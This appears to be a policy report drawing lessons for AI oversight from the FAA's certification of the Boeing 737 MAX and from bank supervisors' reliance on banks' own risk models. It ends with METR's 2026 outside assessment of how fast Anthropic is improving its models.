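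If the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous model, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for each aircraft it delivered. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million.

In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. One of the internal documents recording the simulator test is dated the same day. After the change, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

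During a test flight that June, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft. A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns. The company made minor adjustments, decided that the software didn't violate any real requirement, and did not tell the FAA. In both crashes, a false sensor reading made MCAS activate repeatedly.

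Some of this evidence had not reached Boeing's own managers. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, was one of the two who approved the more powerful version of MCAS. He told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond. If that is true, an FAA official who had asked Teal about MCAS in 2016 could have received an honest but wrong answer.

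### What reached the FAA

Hours after the managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual that tells flight crews how the aircraft works. The FAA officials who agreed knew only about the weaker version. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign.

Three FAA offices had a reason to know about the redesign, but only one of them did.

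| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew of the 2016 redesign before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding how much training pilots needed | Nothing, though it had agreed to take MCAS out of the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's representatives and the certification work | Nothing, because Boeing did not update the certification plans or notify it |
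| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Flight-testing the aircraft with Boeing | Its staff knew, because the change affected their tests, but they did not tell the other offices |

No one at the FAA oversaw the whole certification, so no one was responsible for connecting a change in the flight tests with a decision about pilot training. Boeing also did not submit certification documents on MCAS's increased power, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), which reports on an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

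Boeing also failed to tell the FAA that an alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, a sign that one might be faulty. In August 2017, Boeing complained to its supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. A representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a manual it gave Lion Air a year later described the alert as if it worked. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert by the time a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, and the FAA learned of the fault only after that crash.

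The FAA accepted that its safety rules had not required this alert. But the alert was part of the design the agency had approved, so it had to work on every aircraft Boeing built. People could argue about how much the simulator test mattered, but the alert plainly did not work, and a representative still did not report it. More than three years after the first crash, DeFazio and Larsen, the chairs of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, asked the inspector general to review why the FAA had not held Boeing to account.

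Pressure at work may explain some of the silence. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the former head of the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not think such pressure was a significant issue. The survey cannot show that pressure caused any particular omission, and in several cases representatives raised concerns, though only inside Boeing. The inspector general's auditors concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not give its representatives enough independence.

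### When the FAA had the evidence

Even when the FAA's own experts saw a danger, their managers did not always act on it. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries in an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787, to stop a battery fire from spreading. According to Collins, FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the batteries did not need one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a steel container.

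The House committee calls this kind of deference regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Some FAA employees also saw a problem. In a survey of the agency's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

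The most serious case came after the first MAX crash, which killed all 189 people on board Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. An early draft had named the MCAS software, but the agency deleted the reference. In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful. The agency now had some of the information it had lacked when it approved the aircraft.

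That same month, the FAA used its standard risk assessment method to estimate that, if nobody fixed MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

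Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet would fly for 30 years at constant risk. Fifteen crashes would then mean one every two years on average, and about a 22% chance of at least one during a six-month wait for a repair. The real risk in the first months was probably lower, because Boeing had not yet built most of the fleet, so the forecast did not mean that another crash was imminent. The FAA may have expected the repair to arrive in time, and grounding Boeing's best-selling aircraft would have been expensive for many airlines. But even a 5% chance of another crash is very high for an airliner, and the agency's own analysis gave it a strong reason to ground the fleet or at least explain publicly why it would not.

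The FAA justified its decision by saying it lacked the right data to ground the aircraft. Yet Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year after the forecast that he was not familiar with its details. The FAA had both the evidence and the authority to act on it, but the evidence had apparently not reached one of its most senior safety officials. HSToday, a security news site, reports that the inspector general later found that the FAA's response followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, though with some gaps. The FAA had therefore broadly followed its procedures both when it approved the MAX and when it allowed the aircraft to keep flying.

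### The defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. The death rate per passenger fell by 95% over 20 years, during which the FAA was delegating much of its certification work. In January 2020, an expert committee that the transportation secretary had appointed after the crashes concluded that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an appropriate part of it.

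This record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but weaker evidence that the checks on a new design are strong enough, because pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed to it. The figures for American airlines also exclude both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had approved.

Ending delegation would also create problems, because the FAA would have to hire many engineers, often from the companies it oversees, and they would still depend on the manufacturer's test data. If the FAA had kept all 91 tasks on the MAX, its staff would have examined MCAS more closely, but Boeing still would not have had to show them the 2012 simulator test.

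The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit. In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Gates (2021) reported that the auditors thought much work remained. The inspector general's website still lists two recommendations as open. One is for a better rule on adding new technology to old aircraft designs, and the other is for formal procedures and records in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual.

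When the FAA cleared the repaired MAX to fly again in 2020, it did not delegate the decisions on whether the aircraft met the rules. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing had failed to pass on the same kind of measurement after the test in 2012. A regulator can get a misleading result even from a test it runs itself if the company helps to shape the test.

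### The reforms and the return of Boeing's powers

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it might fail. This rule would have required Boeing to disclose how MCAS worked. The act also makes the FAA approve new representatives individually, lets representatives contact the agency directly, and penalises managers who interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates certain work on new or critical features, it must review the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react.

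These changes address several of the failures in the MCAS case, but they still depend on someone at the company recognising that a piece of information matters and someone at the FAA understanding it.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024). Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing. They also found that Boeing had no record of the work in which its staff removed the panel, so a right to inspect records would not have helped. The fault was in how Boeing built the aircraft, which was not the main concern of the 2020 reforms to how the FAA approves designs.

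A type certificate approves a design, but each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it was built to that design and is safe to fly. The FAA can let Boeing issue these certificates too. It took back the job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then began sharing it with Boeing again in 2025. It restored Boeing's authority for both aircraft in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026).

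In October, the FAA approved the largest version of the MAX after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Congress set these requirements in 2022, and they include an extra source of angle-of-attack data in case a sensor fails.

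Boeing spent about seven years without full power to certify new MAX aircraft. The FAA could use the return of that power as an incentive because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate. An AI regulator cannot offer a similar incentive if developers do not need its permission.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

Boeing gave the FAA what it thought the rules required, but not everything that might have changed the agency's mind. AI developers can do the same in the quarterly risk summaries that California requires. Boeing also presented MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an old system. AI developers have some of the same freedom in describing changes, because the EU's rules let them judge which changes to a model are material enough to report.

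MCAS also became more powerful after FAA officials had formed their view of it. This problem is likely to be worse in AI because internal models change so often. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), so the FAA had more than five years to examine it, but Claude took over much more of Anthropic's research within six months.

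The parallel is weaker on legal power. The FAA had formal authority over the MAX and could have taken back any task it had delegated, even if Boeing often had the real authority. Most AI regulators have no comparable approval to give or withhold.

Aviation also had agreed safety standards. The 10-second response was alarming because FAA guidance assumed four seconds. AI research automation has no such standard, so an official who saw all of a developer's internal figures might still not know which should cause alarm.

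The FAA could also draw on decades of accidents and near misses. Its forecast of 15 crashes came from applying an established method to an aircraft that had already crashed once. There is no similar record of harm from accelerating AI research, so any estimate of the danger depends much more on judgement and is easier for a company or a government to dispute. An air crash is also hard to hide. Investigators recover the flight recorders, and other countries can ground the aircraft if the FAA hesitates, as several did in March 2019. Research inside an AI company could accelerate for months without anything prompting outsiders to investigate.

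## Bank supervision: how regulators relied on banks' own risk models

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees to judge whether a design met its rules. Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have instead let large banks estimate their own risks, and have used those estimates to decide how much capital each bank must hold. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if its restrictions depended on a developer's own estimate of how fast its research was progressing. Banking also offers much better evidence than aviation on how far companies bias such estimates in their own favor, because economists have compared many banks' estimates with each other and with what happened later.

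### Why supervisors let banks measure their own risk

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. A bank might fund 100 in loans with 92 borrowed from depositors and other lenders and 8 from shareholders. If its borrowers fail to repay, the shareholders lose up to 8 before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain that governments set a minimum because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift some of the losses to other people. Banks therefore borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. An AI developer deciding whether to pause has the same kind of incentive to take risks, because other people would bear some of the losses.

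In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and regulators that sets international banking standards, agreed on a simple rule known as Basel I. Each type of asset had a risk weight between 0 and 100%, and a bank needed capital equal to at least 8% of the weighted total. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital whether the borrower was very safe or close to failure. Since risky borrowers pay more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer them.

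To do better, supervisors needed to know how risky each loan was, and the banks had the data and staff to estimate it. So supervisors began to accept the banks' internal risk models, which estimate losses statistically, as the basis for capital requirements.

Regulators checked banks' own risk models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before approving it. The bank then had to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far more than a supervisor could examine closely.

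### The 1996 rule for trading losses

The Basel Committee first allowed internal models for market risk, the risk of losses on the shares, bonds and other assets that a bank trades. Banks measured this risk using value at risk (VaR). A bank with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100.

The rule required a ten-day VaR, which banks usually calculated by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10. In this example, that came to $316 million. The bank then multiplied this by at least 3, as a margin for error, so it had to hold at least about $949 million in capital.

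Supervisors check the model by counting exceptions, days when the bank loses more than its VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. The multiplier stays at 3 for up to four exceptions, then rises in steps from the fifth and reaches 4 at the tenth.

This is a better check than most regulators have on a self-report, but it can miss a bank that understates its risk and penalize one that doesn't. Suppose a bank's trading results follow a bell curve and it reports a VaR that is 12% too low. It should expect about five exceptions a year, twice as many as a bank with an accurate model, but it has a 44% chance of four or fewer, which would bring no penalty. A bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more, which would raise its multiplier.

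The largest increase in the multiplier is also a mild penalty. A bank that reports its VaR 25% too low should expect about ten exceptions a year, enough to raise the multiplier to 4. But 4 times three-quarters is 3, so the bank would end up with the same capital requirement as an honest one, after holding a quarter less capital until the exceptions added up. Supervisors can also deter false reports by increasing their scrutiny or making the bank fix its model. But the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection should exceed the gain from a false report, and the multiplier alone would often be too small for that.

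VaR also fails to show how large the losses on the worst days might be. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, the average loss on those days. Models and Risk's *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) noted that the 1996 rule was still essentially in effect.

An AI regulator could copy this check by asking developers to forecast their own progress and counting how often they were wrong. But a bank's trading desk tests its forecast 250 times a year, while a developer releases only a few major models. With one forecast a quarter at the 99% level, an accurate developer would be wrong about once in 25 years, and a careless one might still go a decade without a miss. The forecasts would therefore have to cover something developers can measure weekly, such as how many research tasks their agents finish without help.

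### The Basel II formula for loans

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, extended internal models to loans. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula converts these estimates into capital. For a mortgage, the capital per unit of loan is

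LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD].

G converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and N converts it back. R is the correlation between borrowers, or how strongly they tend to default together. The Basel Committee set it at 0.15 for mortgages. The term that starts with N is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse. The formula then subtracts the PD, because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from interest and reserves.

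Suppose a bank would lose 25% of a mortgage if the borrower defaulted, and it lowers its estimate of the probability of default from 1% to 0.5%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| After subtracting the PD | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Capital required, at an LGD of 25% | 2.5% of the loan | 1.6% of the loan |

The lower estimate cuts required capital by 38%, or about $95 million on $10 billion of mortgages, although the borrowers are the same.

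Defaults cluster in bad years, so a supervisor may not be able to tell from actual defaults that a bank's estimate is half the true figure. If the true PD is 1% and the formula's assumptions hold, the default rate in a large pool of mortgages will be 0.5% or less in about 45% of years. A bank that claimed a PD of 0.5% could easily look accurate for a year or two, and for longer during a housing boom.

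### The collapse of Bear Stearns

Before 2004, no American agency supervised the large investment banks as whole groups. That year the SEC created a voluntary programme to do so, called Consolidated Supervised Entities. It directly oversaw five firms: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The firms had an incentive to join because the European Union threatened to restrict their operations there if no regulator supervised the whole group, and because the programme let them use their own models to calculate capital.

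Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Rumours spread that it was short of cash, and within a week lenders were refusing to renew even loans backed by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend with financing from the Federal Reserve. The fullest account of how the SEC oversaw the firm is an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008).

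According to its own data, Bear Stearns met the programme's capital requirement the whole time, including in its final week. But its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, was about 33 to 1, so a fall of roughly 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders. The programme set no limit on leverage. The older rules had not firmly capped it either, because firms outside the programme could choose a different test instead of a 15 to 1 limit on a related measure.

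Bear Stearns's internal models were weakest where the firm took the most risk. Its main business was mortgage securities, but its risk managers specialised in other products and apparently never finished the necessary review of mortgage models before the crisis. Traders seem to have hedged with different models from those used to calculate the reported VaR. The auditors also found that the firm used VaR more for reporting to its regulator than for managing its own risks, so the SEC was monitoring a number that mattered little to the people taking the risks. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by asking for the measurements that a developer's managers use to make decisions, as well as the figures the company prepares for officials.

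SEC staff knew about many of these problems. They had seen Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings grow, occasionally past the firm's own limits, and they knew that its leverage was high and its risk management was understaffed. In 2006 they discussed trouble at one of its subsidiaries that involved, in the view of the auditors' outside expert, exactly the types of risk that led to the American mortgage crisis a year later. The staff did not press the firm to reduce its exposure, and they never discussed with its board or senior executives how much risk it was willing to take.

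The SEC also admitted four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. The rules required outside auditors to review each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do it.

The SEC's test of whether a firm could survive a shortage of cash assumed that it could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns was more realistic about this, and in November 2006 it began to plan for a crisis in which it could not. By early March 2008 it had $21 billion in cash and assets it could sell quickly, against a requirement of $5 billion, but it still collapsed later that month.

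The audit did not claim that poor oversight caused the collapse. SEC officials argued that the firm's use of crisis scenarios followed industry practice and that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee the scale of the housing decline. That is a reasonable defence of the staff, but it also shows that comparing one firm's model with others is of little use to a regulator if they all miss the same danger.

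The auditors made 26 recommendations, including that the SEC be more sceptical of firms' risk models and reconsider whether to limit leverage. Officials agreed with 21, but the SEC closed the programme on 26 September 2008, the day it released the audit. By then, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the last two firms were becoming ordinary bank groups supervised by the Federal Reserve, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

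In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the programme, and that Congress had never given any agency specific authority over them. This probably explains part of the programme's failure. The auditors' expert thought SEC staff had acted as if they had no mandate to demand more capital from a firm that met the minimum. But the SEC could have finished its inspections and insisted on outside auditors without a new law. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also depends on companies' consent, could make the same kinds of mistake.

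### Evidence that banks shade their estimates

Bear Stearns was only one bank. Economists have tested whether banks in general underreport risk by comparing pairs of estimates that should match.

Germany's introduction of Basel II created one such situation. Banks moved their loans to internal models one portfolio at a time, over several years. A company could therefore borrow from two banks that both estimated its probability of default (PD) within a year, with the estimate affecting the capital requirement for one loan but not yet for the other. Behn and colleagues had data on 1,603 banks, 45 of which had adopted internal models. For the same company in the same year, PD estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that difference reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

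The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. Using the actual rates would have raised the banks' required capital on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans their models covered, which suggests they knew how risky the loans were.

The gap need not mean that anyone lied. It came mainly from new loans, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched to the new rules. Behn and colleagues think that once estimates affected how much capital banks had to hold, banks' incentives for using and maintaining their models changed, and the models became less accurate. The same could happen to a developer's measure of its own speed if crossing a threshold had unwelcome consequences. Staff would still make defensible choices about what to count, but those choices would tend to favour the lower figure.

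*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' VaR figures with their later trading losses. Its main sample covered 16 large commercial banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and about 1.5 from 2007 to 2009. Supervisors who studied only the five years before the crisis could have concluded that the models were too cautious.

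Volatile markets explain part of that jump. To separate the effect of incentives, Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. A bank short of capital may well take more risk, but if it reported its VaR honestly, the VaR would rise with the risk and the number of exceptions would stay about the same.

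Another possibility is that the banks with the worst models lost the most capital and their models then kept being wrong. To address this, Begley and colleagues looked at the threshold of five exceptions, which brings extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just short of it. They favour the explanation that a bank past the threshold already faces most of the penalty, so it loses less by under-reporting again. This evidence is not conclusive, because a bank with more past exceptions may simply have a worse model. But AI thresholds could create a similar incentive. Once a developer has announced that it has met one, as Anthropic did in November, it may have less to lose by understating any further acceleration.

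In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the default probabilities that 15 very large banks estimated between 2010 and 2013 for borrowers that several of them lent to jointly. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same borrower, by as much as one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33%. The effect was stronger for large loans, risky borrowers and private companies, which outsiders know least about.

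The link between low capital and low risk estimates persisted when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics. These should include any general optimism that might lead a bank both to hold little capital and to trust its borrowers. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. One reason for caution is that some of these banks were still in a trial period, when the older rules set their capital requirements, so they had a less direct incentive to understate risk than the banks in Germany.

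Banks can lower their reported risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported VaR differed systematically with the type of simulation and the amount of past data a bank used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods.

The Basel Committee measured how much such choices matter by giving 17 banks in nine jurisdictions the same imaginary trading portfolios. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that, for the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the resulting capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the average. At the midpoint of 27%, a bank one standard deviation above the average would need about 1.7 times as much capital as one that far below it, for the same assets. Most of the variation came from modelling choices that the rules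 allowed. When the Committee removed differences in three of those choices, including the length of the data period, the variation in VaR fell by about a third.

This test cannot show which banks were right, or whether any of them was trying to hold less capital. The Committee also thought some variety was desirable, because banks that all used the same model might make the same mistake and react to it at the same time. But an official who saw only one bank's figure could not have known how much it depended on the bank's method.

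An AI regulator could run a similar test fairly cheaply. It could give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same research records, with commercially sensitive details removed, and ask each to estimate how much AI had sped up the work. The spread of answers would show how much of the difference between published figures comes from method. The economists' studies would be much harder to copy, because they needed either many companies estimating the same quantity or a record of what happened afterwards. AI has only a few frontier developers, and they mostly measure different things.

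### How much the models were to blame

Banks misleading regulators with their models explains at most part of the financial crisis. American commercial banks had not yet adopted Basel II when the crisis began, so the fixed weights of Basel I still determined the capital required for their ordinary loans. Internal models for loans therefore cannot explain why those banks had too little capital. The 1996 rule did apply to their trading, but the capital it required was a modest part of the total. Among the banks that Begley and colleagues studied, the VaR-based requirement in 2008 averaged about 4% of tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, and never exceeded about 13%.

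Rules that leave banks no discretion can also fail badly. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Viral Acharya that low fixed weights for mortgage-backed securities made them so attractive that they endangered the whole financial system. Supervisors had misjudged the risk, and every bank that followed the rule had a reason to buy the same securities. Officials also misjudged risks they could see in the case of Bear Stearns.

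The studies still show that internal models made banks less safe than the rules intended. Only the largest banks could afford to build the models, which gave them an advantage over smaller banks. In Germany, the banks that used them increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. Requiring AI developers to produce elaborate measurements of their own research might favour the biggest companies for the same reason.

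### Stress tests run by the supervisor

After the crisis, supervisors kept banks' internal models but relied on them less, partly by running their own calculations. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve tested how the 19 largest American bank groups would cope with a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. In the annual tests that followed, banks supply detailed data on their assets, but the Federal Reserve chooses the hypothetical recession and estimates the losses with its own models. The results help set each bank's capital requirement.

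A bank gains much less from understating its risks when supervisors run their own stress tests, but the supervisors have to choose scenarios that would expose the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the annual tests, but the 2022 scenario would probably not have exposed this weakness.

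In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for public comment. In February 2026, it froze the related capital requirements until 2027 while it considered the responses. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also helps banks arrange their assets to suit the test.

In an AI version, a government institute would choose a set of research tasks, run them on each developer's best internal model and score the results itself. It could test the company as well as the model, for example by having randomly chosen teams work without AI for two weeks and measuring how much less work they finished. It could also ask a developer to show how its staff would review its output if research went five times as fast. The institute would need legal access to internal models and would have to keep changing the tasks so that developers could not train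 for them.

### Leverage ratios

A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of how risky they are. The Basel Committee's international minimum, part of the Basel III reforms, is 3%. A bank that held only mortgages like those in the earlier example would need 3 in capital for every 100 in loans whether it estimated the PD at 1% or 0.5%, so lowering the estimate would not reduce the requirement. Choosing safer borrowers wouldn't reduce it either, which is why supervisors use the ratio as a backstop alongside the risk-based rules.

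A 3% minimum is also quite low, since it allows assets of up to 33 times capital. Bear Stearns was at roughly that level before it failed, although the Basel definition counts some commitments that a simple ratio leaves out. In July 2013, American agencies proposed a tougher version for the country's eight largest banking groups, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, and the resulting requirement was 5%. Regulators later decided that this level discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds, so since April 2026 the requirement has been between about 3.5% and 4.25%, depending on the group.

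The AI counterpart would be a crude number that does not depend on anyone's judgement of risk or speed. One candidate is the computing power a developer devotes to AI research divided by the number of people who do or supervise that research. Auditors could check both figures, and a large rise in the ratio could automatically trigger an outside review, regardless of the developer's own estimate of its speed-up. However, the ratio would miss speed-ups that came from better software rather than new chips, and a developer could lower it by hiring reviewers who had little to do. It would also treat safety research and capabilities research alike.

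### Output floors

An output floor lets a bank use its own models but limits how far they can lower its capital requirement. Under Basel III, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. For a bank that holds only mortgages with a standard weight of 30%, and leaving aside the leverage ratio, the standard requirement would be 2.4% of the loans (8% × 30%), and the floor would be 1.74%. If the bank honestly reported a probability of default of 1%, it would need 2.5%, so the floor would not affect it. If it reported 0.5% instead, it would need 1.74% rather than 1.56%, so it would still keep about four-fifths of the reduction from halving its estimate.

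Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. The EU began at 50% in 2025, moved to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain will start in January 2027. The United States has a stricter kind of floor, under a 2010 law that stops large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement at all. American agencies proposed changes to capital rules for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's note on Columbia Law School's finance blog.

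For AI, the regulator would calculate a standard estimate of each developer's speed-up and let the company argue for a lower one, within limits. If the standard estimate was 100% and the developer's own was 40%, then with a floor of 72.5% the regulator would use 72.5%. The developer would still have a reason to measure carefully, but would gain much less from an unusually low figure.

AI does not yet have a standard estimate that a regulator could attach such a floor to. That estimate would also have to come from something other than the developer's own judgement. In its trading tests, the Basel Committee found that one existing floor varied even more between banks than the model results it was meant to limit, because the banks had also used their own models to calculate the floor.

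## Outside assessors with access to company data

On 5 November 2026, METR published the closest thing yet to an outside estimate of a developer's speed. METR chose the methods and wrote the conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the data and decided how much of it to make public.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also studied forecasts of a future model's results, according to a passage of the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees.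 Those dates let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those the public had used.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what staff told it.

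METR disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### What the benchmark index measures

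METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score. The benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers.

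METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to do the analysis, some of which matter more. Capability has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Whether it does depends partly on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

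The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be a fair figure for Anthropic.

Data on unreleased models was the best reason to send in an outside assessor. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A single jump might come from one larger model or one good idea, whereas we would expect a lasting increase in the rate if AI were continually helping with the research. The internal models' scores make the single jump much less plausible. When dprkay redrew the chart, a jump followed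 by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. That is a smaller acceleration than METR's, but still a large one.

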